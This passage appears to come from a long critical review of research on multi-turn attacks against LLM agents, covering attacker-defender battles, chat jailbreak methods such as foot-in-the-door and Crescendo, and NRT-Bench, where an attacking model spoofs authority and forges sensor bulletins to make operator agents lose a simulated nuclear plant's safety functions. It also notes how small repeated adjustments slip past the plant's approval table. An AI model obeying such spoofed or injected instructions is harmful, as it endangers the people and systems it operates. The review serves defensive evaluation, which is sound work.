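The transcripts suggest that the two failures have little in common. In one battle, Opus refused to share the password, then used it as an example while explaining how to encode special characters. In a battle over the paper, Gemini accepted forged reviewer scores that the attacker had added to the rebuttal as a correction. The forged scores resemble the false sensor bulletin because both replace a genuine value with a false one from a source that has no right to change it.

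Jain and colleagues then added a paragraph to the defender's instructions, telling it to trust the main task over later additions that contradict it. In 540 battles over six scenarios, with Opus as attacker, successful attacks fell from 110 to 70 of 270. They fell to zero in two scenarios, from 13 of 45 in the paper-review scenario and from 10 of 45 in one where the attacker claims the authority of a game master. The password scenario stayed at 18 of 45, as one would expect, because that attack doesn't depend on a contradiction. Changes in the other three scenarios were small enough to be due to chance.

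The rule would be hard to adopt in a control room, where genuine corrections also arrive later than the information they correct. In a pilot study with ordinary tasks, 23 of 30 answers were helpful with the paragraph and 22 of 30 without it, but the study was far too small to show whether the paragraph affects helpfulness.

A model's score also depends on the software around it. Jain and colleagues ran a competition in March and April 2026 where every team had to use the same open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b. The teams wrote the rest of the attacker or defender themselves, including the prompts, memory and output handling. The finals had 18,422 battles on the 21 scenarios, with at most ten rounds each. Attack success rates ranged from 8.5% against the best defender to 32.2% against the worst, excluding two defenders with many technical failures.

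The more secure defenders were not noticeably less helpful on ordinary requests, but the helpfulness tests used different scenarios and possibly earlier versions of the teams' software.

### Luck or learning

For k independent attempts with a chance p each, the earlier calculation of at least one success becomes

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 1% and k = 15, this gives 1 − 0.99¹⁵, or about 14%. Gemini's rise from 1.0% to 16.8% is only slightly more than an attacker who learned nothing might have achieved, so the rise alone is poor evidence of adaptation. Luck could also explain later failures in the models that had none in the first round, because zero successes in 315 battles is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.2% per attempt, which would give about 17% over 15 rounds.

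However, the formula tends to overestimate how often plain retrying succeeds, because it assumes that all scenarios are equally hard. Suppose the 1% is an average, and a tenth of the scenarios have a 10% chance per attempt while the rest have none. At least one of fifteen attempts would then succeed in about 8% of battles, rather than the 14% the formula gives.

The timing of the wins also counts against pure luck. The attackers won 3 battles in the first round and 32 in the next two. Each win takes a battle out of play, so if the attackers had merely repeated themselves, the expected number of new wins could not have risen from one round to the next. Something evidently changed after the first round, but the attackers may just have started with a cautious probe.

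Jain and colleagues tested this directly by removing the attacker's history. In three scenarios, with Opus and GPT-5.4 as attackers and defenders, some attackers could see their earlier attempts and the results, while others started afresh each time. Both groups had 15 attempts per battle. The attackers with history won 13 of 36 battles, and those without it won none. If each attempt without history had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of losing all 36 battles would be about 0.4%. The success rate of plain retrying was therefore probably below the 1% used in the worked example.

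Two of the 13 wins were approvals of repaired code, but the result is still clear without them, at 11 to 0. Opus was the attacker in 11 of the 13, so the benefit of history seems to depend heavily on which model is using it. The experiment doesn't show what the attackers learned from that history. They saw the defender's replies and the scorer's feedback, but they also saw their own failed attempts, which could help them avoid sending nearly the same text 15 times. A third group that saw only its own attempts would have shown how much the replies mattered. A real outsider might not get feedback like the scorer's.

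### When the defender remembers too

The defenders in those battles kept no memory between rounds. An operator agent's record of earlier steps might help it detect an attack in progress, or might give the attacker material to use in later steps.

Jain and colleagues compared the two cases with Opus as attacker, in three scenarios with three defenders. They also varied whether the attacker's instructions were written for a defender that forgets or one that remembers. Each combination had 54 battles.

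| Attacker's instructions | Defender forgets | Defender remembers |
|---|---|---|
| For a defender that forgets | 57.4% | 31.5% |
| For a defender that remembers | 3.7% | 14.8% |

Memory cut the attack success rate from 57.4% to 31.5% when the attacker's instructions stayed the same. This conflicts with the usual account of multi-turn attacks, in which a long shared conversation weakens the defender. However, 12 of the 14 battles that account for the drop came from one scenario, in which the defender extracts action items from a meeting transcript. Memory made little difference in the password scenario and none in the paper-review scenario.

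The tailored instructions may simply have been worse, since they also did badly against defenders without memory. The 14.8% therefore doesn't prove that a defender with memory can withstand an attacker who plans for it. In the battles that used these instructions, the attacker did better against defenders with memory (8 wins) than against those without (2 wins), though counts this small could differ by chance. A different escalation strategy might also have done better. The experiment shows that a defender's memory can hurt an attacker who keeps making fresh attempts, but it provides much less evidence about a skilled attacker using something like Crescendo.

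### More tries, more text or a better plan

Li, Wulianghai and colleagues studied the same question in ordinary chat jailbreaks. Apart from allowing more tries, a longer attack might work because the amount of earlier text weakens the model's safety training, which they call the accumulation hypothesis, or because the attacker has arranged that text well, which they call the organisation hypothesis. Their experiments supported the organisation hypothesis more.

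One experiment compared a direct harmful request, rewording that request after each refusal, and an escalation method called foot-in-the-door, which starts with safe topics and steadily moves to more sensitive ones. The success rates were 12%, 18% and 71% on GPT-4o, and 5%, 9% and 44% on Llama-3.3-70B. Rewording and escalation produced conversations of similar length, so neither length nor persistence seems to explain why escalation succeeded more often.

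In another test, they kept the number of turns fixed and varied the order of the lead-up questions. Against Llama-3, increasingly harmful questions succeeded in 82% of cases, compared with 46% for consistently mild questions and 48% for a random order. Against Vicuna-7B, an older and weaker model, mild and escalating questions both succeeded in 96% of cases. Careful planning apparently matters more when the model is somewhat resistant.

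Zhang and colleagues give reasons to doubt the size of such effects. They ran five published multi-turn attacks on 159 harmful requests, first with each attack's own settings and up to 50 exchanges with the model, then with a limit of ten exchanges and no restarts. They also checked what happened if three different LLM judges all had to agree that an attack had succeeded. The results for GPT-5 were:

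| Attack | Own budget and judge | Small budget | Three judges agree | Both restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| Foot-in-the-door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

Three of the attacks succeeded much less often with the smaller budget. All three can backtrack or restart along a different route, so their original success rates partly reflected how much they were allowed to search. Crescendo's success rate hardly changed, and it rose from last place to second once both restrictions applied.

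Foot-in-the-door's success depended little on the larger budget but heavily on a lenient judge. The attack fell from second place to last, and on GPT-4o the stricter judging alone cut its success rate from 86.8% to 17.6%. This weakens the evidence from the first experiment by Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, which used the same kind of attack. A long conversation on a sensitive topic contains plenty of borderline text that a judge can count as success, while a flat refusal contains none. Their second experiment is less vulnerable to this problem because all three versions had the same number of turns, although consistently mild questions may still produce milder answers.

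They also compared three versions of X-Teaming, a system in which several LLMs plan and write the attack. All three had the same limits on turns and retries. Against GPT-4o, the version with a fixed plan succeeded in 54% of cases, the version that adjusted its choices to the replies in 64%, and the version with the full set of planning agents in 82%. The order was the same on three other models. The stronger versions had more planning resources as well as more freedom to adapt, so the gain isn't due to feedback alone. Still, attackers with the same turn limit can have very different success rates.

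The evidence suggests that extra turns do more than give the attacker extra tries. The main support is the history control, where both groups had the same number of tries. The number of tries still explains much of the success of some attacks. There is weaker evidence that a growing conversation itself weakens the defender, and the memory experiment shows that it can make the defender more resistant.

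### Attacks that fit one defender

Messages that an attacker adapts to one defender might work poorly on another. Jain and colleagues sent each recorded sequence of inputs from 62 successful battles, unchanged, three times to each of the three models. The defenders again had no memory.

The sequences succeeded in 125 of 186 trials (67.2%) against the model that had originally failed. The same inputs had worked on that model before, so the failures in the other third of trials show how much a success can depend on chance in the defender's output. Against the other two models, the sequences succeeded in only 44 of 372 trials (11.8%).

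Attacks also transferred better from GPT-5.4 to Gemini than the other way around. Sequences that had succeeded against GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, but sequences that had succeeded against Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114. Attacks that succeed against the more resistant model may be stronger in general, although the two sets also came from different mixtures of scenarios.

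Low transfer doesn't prove that the attackers tailored their messages. Jain and colleagues replayed only sequences that had already beaten one model, and if models have different weaknesses, those sequences would transfer poorly even if every attack had been a lucky guess. Either way, a recorded attack is a much weaker test of a new defender than of the one it beat, and a low success rate in fixed replay may be poor evidence of how the new defender would cope with a live attacker.

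## A simulated nuclear control room under live attack

In NRT-Bench, Lee and colleagues first tested their operators with a live attack, in which an attacking LLM writes each message during the session after seeing some of the previous message's effects. Two defender models each faced eight configurations, with 72 sessions per configuration. One model lost control of the simulated plant in almost a quarter of its sessions, and the other in more than a third. It is less clear how many of those losses the attacker caused, or whether it needed several turns to do so.

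Three of the five authors work for AIM Intelligence and the other two for the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI). AIM Intelligence (2026) advertises both attack engines and guardrails, so it has a commercial interest in the results.

### The plant and its crew

The simulated plant resembles a pressurised-water reactor, in which a primary loop of water carries heat away from the core under enough pressure to prevent boiling. The heat passes to a secondary loop, where water turns to steam and drives a turbine.

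NRT-Bench represents the plant's state with 14 numbers, such as the pressure in the primary loop (15.5 megapascals at the start), the temperature at the core exit and the radiation level in the containment building. Time advances in ticks, and at each tick a deterministic rule updates the numbers according to the scenario and the operators' actions. Alarms have fixed thresholds. For example, one goes off when primary pressure is below 15.1 megapascals and another when it is above 15.9. The operators can act on eleven subsystems, seven of which belong to the safety class, including emergency injection and the backup diesel generator. The other four include the turbine.

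The simulator also recalculates six critical safety functions at every tick. Lee and colleagues took the concept from emergency guidelines for real reactors.

| Safety function | What the simulator monitors |
|---|---|
| Reactivity control | the reactor protection system, the control rod drives and thermal power |
| Core heat removal | the coolant pumps, auxiliary feedwater and the steam generators' water level |
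| Heat sink | the steam system, the condenser and the amount of water in the secondary loop |
| Coolant system integrity | the pressure and amount of water in the primary loop |
| Containment integrity | the building's pressure, temperature and isolation |
| Radioactivity control | radiation in several places, and isolation |

Each function is intact, degraded or lost. An attack succeeds only if a function is lost, which ends the run immediately. Setting off alarms or degrading functions is not enough. Measuring harm this way doesn't require an LLM judge. However, the paper doesn't give the values at which a function counts as lost, so readers can't tell how close a real plant in that state would be to damage.

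Five operator agents run the plant. The senior reactor operator has final command. The reactor operator controls the primary side, and the turbine operator controls the secondary side. An auxiliary field operator may take only low-impact actions. The safety advisor reviews the others' decisions. Half of the configurations omit the safety advisor, leaving a crew of four.

The same model plays every role, so a result for GPT-5.4 mini comes from several copies of it with different instructions. Members of a human crew catch each other's errors partly because they make different mistakes, whereas copies of one model may be more likely to miss the same thing.

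### How the simulator rates an action

The simulator looks up each action's authority level in its fixed table, using the type of action, the class of the subsystem and the mode of the plant. A degraded safety function or an ordinary alarm puts the plant in abnormal mode. A trip-level alarm puts it in emergency mode. These are some of the table's entries:

| Action | Safety class: normal | abnormal | emergency | Other: normal | abnormal | emergency |
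|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor or report | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Minor adjustment | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Major adjustment | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Suppress an ordinary alarm | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Start an emergency safety system | 4 | 4 | 4 | – | – | – |

Suppose an attacker posing as the plant manager asks for a large cut in auxiliary feedwater, the backup water supply to the steam generators, and calls it a routine flow test. If the reactor operator agrees, the resulting command is a major adjustment to a safety-class subsystem, which is level 3 in normal mode and level 4 if an alarm has already put the plant in abnormal mode. The phrase "routine flow test" does not affect the lookup. The same cut to main feedwater, which is outside the safety class, would be level 2 in normal mode and need no approval. The simulator would reject a command to bypass auxiliary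 feedwater, whatever the mode.

The table has two weaknesses. It rates one action at a time, so several small cuts in a row would each be rated level 2 as long as the plant stayed in normal mode. It also can't rate a failure to act, so it offers no protection against an attacker who persuades the crew to delay emergency injection during a coolant leak.

Actions at level 3 and above go to the rule-based approval console. Lee and colleagues use it to see whether the agents send serious actions for approval, how they justify those actions and whether they try to get round the requirement. They don't claim that the console behaves like a human supervisor. A tired supervisor might approve something the console would refuse, and an experienced one might see through a request that satisfies its rules. The console could therefore make the plant look either safer or less safe than it would be under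 human supervision.

### One turn of an attack

The attacker starts each session with a goal and an assigned attack family. It writes one message and sends it through one of the four channels described earlier. Any active guardrails check the message. The operators then read what gets through, discuss it on their internal message system and may issue commands. The simulator rates each command, consults the console if necessary and updates the plant. The attacker then receives a summary and writes its next message. A session lasts at most ten turns.

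All the reported sessions used black-box feedback, in which the attacker receives a summary showing whether a guardrail blocked the message and, if so, which one. The summary also lists the sender and type of each message the operators exchanged in response, with an excerpt of up to 80 characters. The attacker also learns the plant's mode, the number of active alarms and whether any safety function was disturbed.

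An attacker can learn from eighty characters that a false sensor bulletin has worked. For example, "Pressure low. Holding injection until maintenance confirms the sensor fault" would fit within that limit. Most outsiders who sent a forged notice to a real plant would learn much less, but a real attacker could send more than ten messages and take weeks over them.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, wrote the attacks. The software and prompts around it are proprietary, so other researchers can't reproduce the live attack exactly.

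### Results by model and attack family

The eight configurations combine two starting conditions (steady operation or a small coolant leak) with guardrails on or off and a safety advisor present or absent. In each configuration, the attacker tried each of 36 combinations of strategy and goal twice. A few sessions ended in simulator errors, leaving 574 sessions per model. The table gives the share of sessions in which the plant lost a safety function, with 95% intervals in brackets.

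| Attack family | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Authority spoofing | 37.8% (30–46%) | 54.2% (46–62%) |
| Gradual escalation | 29.2% (22–37%) | 50.3% (42–58%) |
| Urgency injection | 18.9% (13–26%) | 34.5% (27–43%) |
| Knowledge-driven extraction | 9.0% (5–15%) | 10.6% (7–17%) |
| All sessions | 23.7% (20.4–27.3%) | 37.5% (33.7–41.4%) |

Lee and colleagues report the intervals for the totals. The intervals for the families are calculated here with the same Wilson formula, assuming 144 sessions per family. That number is inferred from the four family rates, which average out to the totals.

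The overall intervals for the two models don't overlap. They are calculated as if all sessions were independent, although the attacker ran each combination twice in every configuration. If both runs always ended the same way, the effective sample would be only 287 sessions per model, and the intervals would widen to about 19–29% and 32–43%. Claude Haiku 4.5 would still have the clearly higher rate.

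That difference can't be attributed entirely to the defending models, because the attacker wrote new messages for each one. According to the main text, these messages drew on the same catalogue of strategies but were worded differently, although one caption in the paper refers to an "identical attack workload". The attacker may have been luckier against one model, or one model's replies may have given it more to exploit. In the fixed replay, where both models received the same recorded messages, Claude Haiku 4.5 actually did slightly better than GPT-5.4 mini.

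Both models lost the plant more often to authority spoofing than to urgency, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Authority spoofing also succeeded more often than gradual escalation against both models, but that difference is less certain. These rates depend partly on how well DeepSeek-V4-Flash writes each kind of attack, and a different attacker might be better at urgency.

The harm signal doesn't detect leaked instructions, so the low rate for knowledge-driven attacks can't show that the operators' instructions are well protected against extraction, although Lee and colleagues interpret it that way.

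### Sub-goals that the simulator forbids

Lee and colleagues also break the results down by nine sub-goals. Depending on the sub-goal, the plant lost a safety function in 7.8% to 43.8% of sessions with GPT-5.4 mini and 14.1% to 56.2% with Claude Haiku 4.5. Both models had their lowest rate when the attacker tried to mask an alarm on the pressuriser, the tank that controls primary pressure, and their highest when the attacker escalated gradually within a session. The models differed most when the attacker posed as the plant manager to obtain a high-impact action. In those sessions, the plant lost a safety function 24.2% of the time with GPT-5.4 mini and 50.0% with Claude Haiku 4.5.

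When the attacker's sub-goal was to suppress the reactor-trip alarm, the plant lost a safety function in 17.2% and 42.2% of sessions for the two models. The simulator never lets anyone suppress that alarm, so the plant must have failed in some other way. Perhaps the attacker changed its approach, or the operators did something else harmful in response to the messages. Each sub-goal's rate therefore shows how often the plant failed while the attacker was pursuing that sub-goal, which may have had little to do with the failure.

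This also casts doubt on Lee and colleagues' claim that the rate for pressuriser alarms is low because a guardrail blocks forbidden alarm commands before any LLM sees them. The guardrail was on in only half of the configurations, and it also protects the reactor-trip alarm, yet attacks aimed at that alarm led to many more losses.

### Would the plant have failed anyway?

Measuring how much harm the attacker caused requires running the same plant with the same crew and no attacker. Lee and colleagues say they record unsafe actions that occur without an attack as baseline behaviour, separately from attack successes. The July 2026 version of the paper doesn't report how often these actions lead to the loss of a safety function.

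The gap matters most in the four configurations with a coolant leak. The simulator starts the leak at tick 30, and pressure and level alarms follow. The plant enters abnormal mode within the first 50 ticks, then emergency mode, and the integrity of the coolant system is degraded by about tick 80. An attack succeeds if coolant system integrity then goes from degraded to lost. The simulator records which message caused the loss, but because a leak was already in progress, that record alone can't show that the crew would have prevented the loss if there had been no attack.

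LLM operators make mistakes even without an attacker. Seung Geun Kim, who co-wrote NRT-Bench, also worked on a KAERI study of this, *Empirical Evaluation of Single-Agent and Multi-Agent LLM Systems for Nuclear Reactor Control* (Cha, Kim and colleagues, 2026). GPT-4o agents had to shut down and restart a simulated reactor, a procedure with 26 steps and 66 actions. Over 100 trials each, a single agent had a completion rate of 66.12% and a team of three agents 78.46%. The paper defines this rate as the percentage of successful runs, but 100 trials can't produce a fraction of a percent, so the figures are presumably the average share of the procedure completed.

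The single agent failed mainly because it lost track of constraints it had looked up earlier. In the team, a leader agent had to approve each plan, and some runs stalled because the leader kept rejecting plans. The study can't supply the missing baseline for NRT-Bench, because GPT-4o is an old model and failing to finish a restart is different from losing a safety function. But a crew that stalls during a coolant leak could lose control of the plant even without an attack.

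NRT-Bench's results give a rough idea of how much the leak contributed to the losses. Averaged over the four configurations that start in steady operation, the plant lost a safety function in about 17% of sessions for GPT-5.4 mini and 37% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The simulator introduces no fault in steady operation, so these losses must come from the operators' actions, whether or not the attacker prompted those actions. With the leak, the rates were about 31% and 38%. The leak made almost no difference to Claude Haiku 4.5, so it probably doesn't explain most of that model's losses. It nearly doubled the rate for GPT-5.4 mini. The attacker may have exploited a crew that was already busy, or the crew may have handled the leak badly by itself.

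Knowledge-driven attacks, the weakest kind, ended in a loss in about 10% of sessions for both models. The plant would fail at about that rate without an attacker if those messages had no effect, and less often if they did some harm. By this reasoning, the attacker caused the loss in at least 15 of every 100 sessions against GPT-5.4 mini and 27 of every 100 against Claude Haiku 4.5. This assumes that suspicious messages don't put the crew on guard and make the plant safer than it would be with no messages. The attacks probably caused most of the losses, at least for Claude Haiku 4.5, but this is much weaker evidence than runs without an attacker would provide.

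Attack-free control runs are practical to include. *SiLR* (2026), a study of LLM agents in power-system simulators, ran 60 episodes with attacks and 15 matched episodes without. None of the attacks succeeded, and there were no failures in the control episodes either. Zero failures in 15 episodes is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 20%, so a useful control for NRT-Bench would need many more episodes.

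A control group can also show what an agent fails to do because it is cautious. *SentryBench* (2026), a test of agents for public-safety work, includes harmless requests, an idea from research on models that refuse too much. In steady operation, an NRT-Bench crew that ignored every outside message and did nothing would probably get a perfect score, even if one of those messages was a genuine warning about a faulty sensor.

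### Three turns out of ten

Lee and colleagues designed NRT-Bench around attacks that develop over several turns. The simulator also accepts single-message attacks, which they describe as a baseline for comparison with older jailbreak tests. They report no results for these attacks in the July 2026 version. In an appendix on session limits, they write that almost all breaches occur within the first three turns, but they give no count for each turn.

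This is much earlier than we would expect if an attacker had the same chance of success on each of ten turns. In that case, a success rate of 37.5% per session would mean about 4.6% per turn, and only about a third of the breaches would come in the first three turns. In the 15-round battles that Jain and colleagues ran, about a third of the attackers' wins did come by round three. In NRT-Bench, attacks that don't work quickly seem to hardly ever work.

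This may be because each model is vulnerable to only some strategies, so further messages using other strategies achieve little. In the leak scenario, the timing of the leak may also matter. The paper doesn't say how many ticks pass in a turn, so readers can't tell whether early breaches coincide with the worst of the leak.

It matters whether most breaches "within three turns" come on the first turn or the third. If most come on the first, the live attack is close to a single-message test and the feedback explains little of its success, whereas by the third turn the attacker may have learned from two summaries. Gradual escalation was one of the two most successful attack families, even though it presumably needs at least one harmless message first. This suggests that preparation helps, though one or two messages may be enough.

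The planned dataset will answer only part of this. Lee and colleagues intend to publish 217 of the recorded sessions on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, but the site's page for their paper still listed no dataset on 23 July 2026. Their selection excludes sessions with fewer than three attacker turns, which removes every breach on the first or second turn. Because it covers only attack sessions, it also would not supply the missing runs without an attacker.

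### Small models on both sides

Both defenders are small models, although Lee and colleagues call them frontier models. Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5 in October 2025 and OpenAI released GPT-5.4 mini in March 2026, and both companies have since released stronger models. The live results therefore can't be used to estimate how the best models now available would perform. A stronger model might notice that a plant manager shouldn't be ordering a cut in feedwater, but it could also be better at finding a way to carry out the order, so this needs testing.

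The attacker was a light model too, and a stronger one might well have succeeded more often. Lee and colleagues did not test the white-box setting, in which the attacker sees the operators' internal messages. They also left out two of the four scenarios they had built, a power blackout and a ruptured steam-generator tube.

Running the live attack again with newer defenders would show whether they lose the plant less often, but not exactly why, because the attacker would write different messages for them. To compare defenders on the same attacks, researchers have to record the messages and replay them.

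## The same attacks replayed against four models

To compare defenders on equal terms, Lee and colleagues replayed 149 recorded attack sessions against four models. Two were the models from the live attack, and the others were Gemma 4 26B from Google DeepMind and Qwen3.5-35B from Alibaba, whose weights anyone can download. Of these two downloadable models, only Qwen3.5-35B is a reasoning model. As before, one model played every role in the crew in each replay.

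The four models failed to protect the plant at similar rates, but seldom in the same sessions. Lee and colleagues conclude that the models' weaknesses are "nearly disjoint" and that a panel of different models could protect a plant better than any one of them. The replay supports both claims much less strongly than it seems to.

### What stays the same in a replay

For each recording, the simulator restores the original starting condition, guardrails and crew. It delivers the recorded messages word for word and in order until the plant loses a safety function or the messages run out. Every model faces the same attacks, so none is disadvantaged by a luckier or more skilful attacker, and researchers can compare the models session by session as well as by their totals.

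Every defender receives the same messages, but only the first message reaches them all in the same circumstances. Suppose the attacker opens with the false sensor bulletin, and the original crew replies that it will wait for a technician. The attacker then poses as the technician in the next message. In a replay, a crew that dismissed the bulletin as a forgery still gets the technician's message, which no longer makes much sense. The plant may also be in a different state by then, because the two crews took different actions.

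A recording can also be shorter than a full attack, because it stops at the message that worked. If that was the third message, the next defender receives three messages instead of ten, and the attack ends there even if all three fail.

The paper's abstract attributes the losses in the replay to "adaptive multi-turn attacks". The attacker adapted when it first wrote the messages, but it couldn't adapt to the crews in the replay. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, describing the test as a replay benchmark and leaving new attacks for each defender to future work.

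### Four totals that don't support a ranking

| Defender model | Sessions lost, of 149 | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 | 8.7% | 5–14% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 17 | 11.4% | 7–18% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 17 | 11.4% | 7–18% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 18 | 12.1% | 8–18% |

The Wilson intervals, calculated here from the counts, overlap almost completely. Because all four models faced the same sessions, they can also be compared in pairs, which can detect smaller differences. Claude Haiku 4.5 shared only six of its losses with any other model. Even if it shared all six with Gemma 4 26B, there would be 7 sessions that only Haiku lost and 12 that only Gemma lost. Two equally vulnerable models would produce a split at least that uneven about 36% of the time.

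The paper's main text calls the 149 sessions the test split of the dataset, but an appendix lists them as the training split and gives the test split only 43 sessions. If the appendix is right, a guardrail trained on the training split can't be fairly compared with the published rates, because it would have been trained on the same attacks.

### Where each model lost

Lee and colleagues argue that the similar totals hide different weaknesses. They report rates for each attack family, and these counts follow from them:

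| Attack family | Sessions | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma 4 26B | Qwen3.5-35B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority spoofing | 31 | 7 (22.6%) | 5 (16.1%) | 4 (12.9%) | 2 (6.5%) |
| Gradual escalation | 41 | 2 (4.9%) | 5 (12.2%) | 3 (7.3%) | 5 (12.2%) |
| Urgency injection | 48 | 4 (8.3%) | 2 (4.2%) | 8 (16.7%) | 8 (16.7%) |
| Knowledge-driven extraction | 29 | 4 (13.8%) | 1 (3.4%) | 3 (10.3%) | 2 (6.9%) |

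GPT-5.4 mini had the most trouble with authority spoofing and the least with gradual escalation, and the two open-weight models did worst against urgency attacks. These differences could be real, but the counts are too small to show it. The widest gap in percentage points is in authority spoofing, with 7 losses for GPT-5.4 mini and 2 for Qwen3.5-35B. Two equally vulnerable models would differ by at least that much about 15% of the time. They would differ by as much as the 8 and 2 losses under urgency about 9% of the time, and with 24 such comparisons in the table, we should expect one or two gaps that unlikely by chance.

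The sub-goals divide the sessions further, into groups of 13 to 20. Each model had a different worst sub-goal:

| Defender model | Worst sub-goal | Sessions lost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | obtain a high-impact action by posing as the plant manager | 5 of 19 (26.3%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | get an action past the approval console | 3 of 14 (21.4%) |
| Gemma 4 26B | suppress a pressuriser alarm | 7 of 18 (38.9%) |
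| Qwen3.5-35B | escalate gradually within the session | 4 of 13 (30.8%) |

Lee and colleagues take this as further evidence that the models have separate weaknesses, but the four models' worst sub-goals would all differ about 46% of the time if each were drawn at random from the nine. The approval console was hardly a weakness specific to Claude Haiku 4.5, since GPT-5.4 mini also lost 3 of those 14 sessions.

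Gemma 4 26B's 38.9% rate is the result most likely to reflect a real weakness, since GPT-5.4 mini lost only one of the same 18 sessions. But it is also the highest of 36 rates (nine sub-goals for each of four models), so it may be high partly by chance, and its interval runs from about 20% to 61%. A plant operator choosing between these models should treat the profiles as suggestions for further tests.

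It is also unclear how far a sub-goal's difficulty is fixed. Masking the pressuriser alarm was the least successful sub-goal against both models in the live attack, but in the replay it led to more losses across the four models than any other sub-goal.

### Why Claude Haiku 4.5 looks better in the replay

Of the two models attacked live, Claude Haiku 4.5 had losses in more sessions (37.5%, against 23.7% for GPT-5.4 mini). But in the replay, it had the lowest loss rate of the four models.

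Haiku's slight lead in the replay, 13 losses against 17, could easily be due to chance. But the disappearance of the large disadvantage it had live needs an explanation. If the ratio between the two live loss rates had carried over, Haiku would have lost about 27 of the replayed sessions.

One possible reason is that the attacker can no longer adapt. In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, attackers who couldn't see their earlier attempts won no battles, so we would expect lower rates in a replay, and both models' rates did fall. But this could explain the reversal only if the attacker relied more on feedback when attacking Haiku.

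The rates by attack family give mixed evidence on whether lost adaptation explains the drop in replay. Gradual escalation should drop most because each step builds on the crew's last reply. It did for GPT-5.4 mini, falling from 29.2% to 4.9%. For Haiku, urgency fell most, from 34.5% to 4.2%, although an urgent message should depend less on what came before. Lost adaptation therefore fits the results for GPT-5.4 mini better than those for Haiku, which had the larger drop. Almost all live breaches also came within three turns, which left the attacker little time to learn.

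Another possibility is that the attacker wrote the recorded messages for a different model. Lee and colleagues say they generated the attacks partly against a "seed defender", which they don't name. Some evidence suggests it was GPT-5.4 mini. They selected the recordings from a pool of 574 sessions, which is one model's share of the live attack. None of the 149 selected recordings comes from the configuration with steady operation, all guardrails and a safety advisor, because every recording there scored as a clear failure for the attacker. This nearly fits GPT-5.4 mini, which lost the plant in 1 of 72 sessions in that configuration during the live attack. Haiku lost it in 31, so it is very unlikely to have been the seed defender.

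If so, GPT-5.4 mini faced attacks developed against it, while Haiku faced attacks developed against another model. Jain and colleagues found that recorded attacks worked far more often on the original defender than on other models. But Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3.5-35B also faced attacks developed against another model, and they lost about as often as GPT-5.4 mini. Either those two models are weaker in general, or being the original defender was only a small disadvantage.

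The selection of sessions changed the mix of configurations and attack families, but this doesn't explain the reversal. Lee and colleagues removed sessions with errors, ambiguous scores or fewer than three attacker turns, and some in which a single guardrail had blocked the attack. Reweighting the live results to match the replay's mix of configurations gives 26.6% for GPT-5.4 mini and 37.3% for Haiku, and matching its mix of attack families gives 23.7% and 38.3%.

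The three-turn minimum could matter more because it removes the attacks that beat the original defender fastest. It probably lowered the rates for every model, but most for the original defender. If the original defender was GPT-5.4 mini, the filter should have made it look safer relative to Haiku, but the opposite happened.

The origin of the attacks seems the most likely of the three explanations for the reversal, with lost adaptation and filtering helping to explain why all the rates are low. A better test would record equal numbers of attacks against each of the four models and replay every set against all of them several times. This replay provides little reason to prefer Haiku to GPT-5.4 mini for a plant that might face a live attacker.

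### How much the failures overlap

Of the 149 sessions, 50 led to a loss for at least one model, and none led to a loss for all four. The claim that the models' weaknesses are nearly disjoint is based on these counts.

The four models had 65 losses between them, spread over 50 sessions. If every attack that beat a stronger model had also beaten the weaker ones, only 18 sessions would have produced a loss, the number for Gemma 4 26B. The count would have been 65 if no two models had lost the same session. The observed 50 is closer to 65, but we also need to compare it with the number expected if the models' losses were unrelated.

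Suppose each model keeps its own loss rate and its losses are independent of the other models' losses. The expected number of sessions with at least one loss is

149 × (1 − 136/149 × 132/149 × 132/149 × 131/149) ≈ 55

where each fraction is the share of sessions that one model survived. The expected number lost by all four is

149 × (13/149 × 17/149 × 17/149 × 18/149) ≈ 0.02

We can therefore conclude almost nothing from finding no such session, because we would expect only two even if they occurred at a hundred times the chance rate.

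The paper also reports that 37 sessions beat exactly one model. The other 13 sessions account for the remaining 28 losses, so two models must have lost in 11 of them and three models in 2. The full comparison is:

| Models that lost the session | Observed | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 93.8 |
| One | 37 | 46.0 |
| Two | 11 | 8.4 |
| Three | 2 | 0.7 |
| Four | 0 | 0.02 |

The losses overlap slightly more than they would by chance. If each model's losses fell on random sessions, 50 or fewer sessions would include a loss about 3% of the time. This is weak evidence that the models share weaknesses, and there is no sign of the lower-than-chance overlap that "nearly disjoint" suggests.

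The comparison depends on what we mean by independent. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, points out that two models can agree more often than this simple formula predicts because some questions are hard for every model. Similarly, some of the recorded attacks are presumably better than others, which would produce extra overlap. Calculating separately for each sub-goal accounts for part of this variation in quality, but it only lowers the expected number of sessions with a loss from 55 to 54. Attacks may also vary in quality within a sub-goal.

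Each model also faced each session only once, with a single random seed. If one model had an 11% chance of losing each session, four runs of that model would produce almost the same table, with about 55 sessions lost at least once and practically none lost four times. The differences between models in the table could therefore be due to chance rather than different weaknesses.

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested seven safeguards around older chat models, mainly Vicuna-7B. Before comparing the safeguards, they ran the same attack method more than once on the undefended model and checked whether it succeeded on the same harmful requests. The correlation between runs was 0.62, where 1 would mean identical results and 0 no relation. No pair of safeguards had a correlation clearly above that level. Much of the correlation between safeguards arose because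 attacks succeed more easily on some requests than on others.

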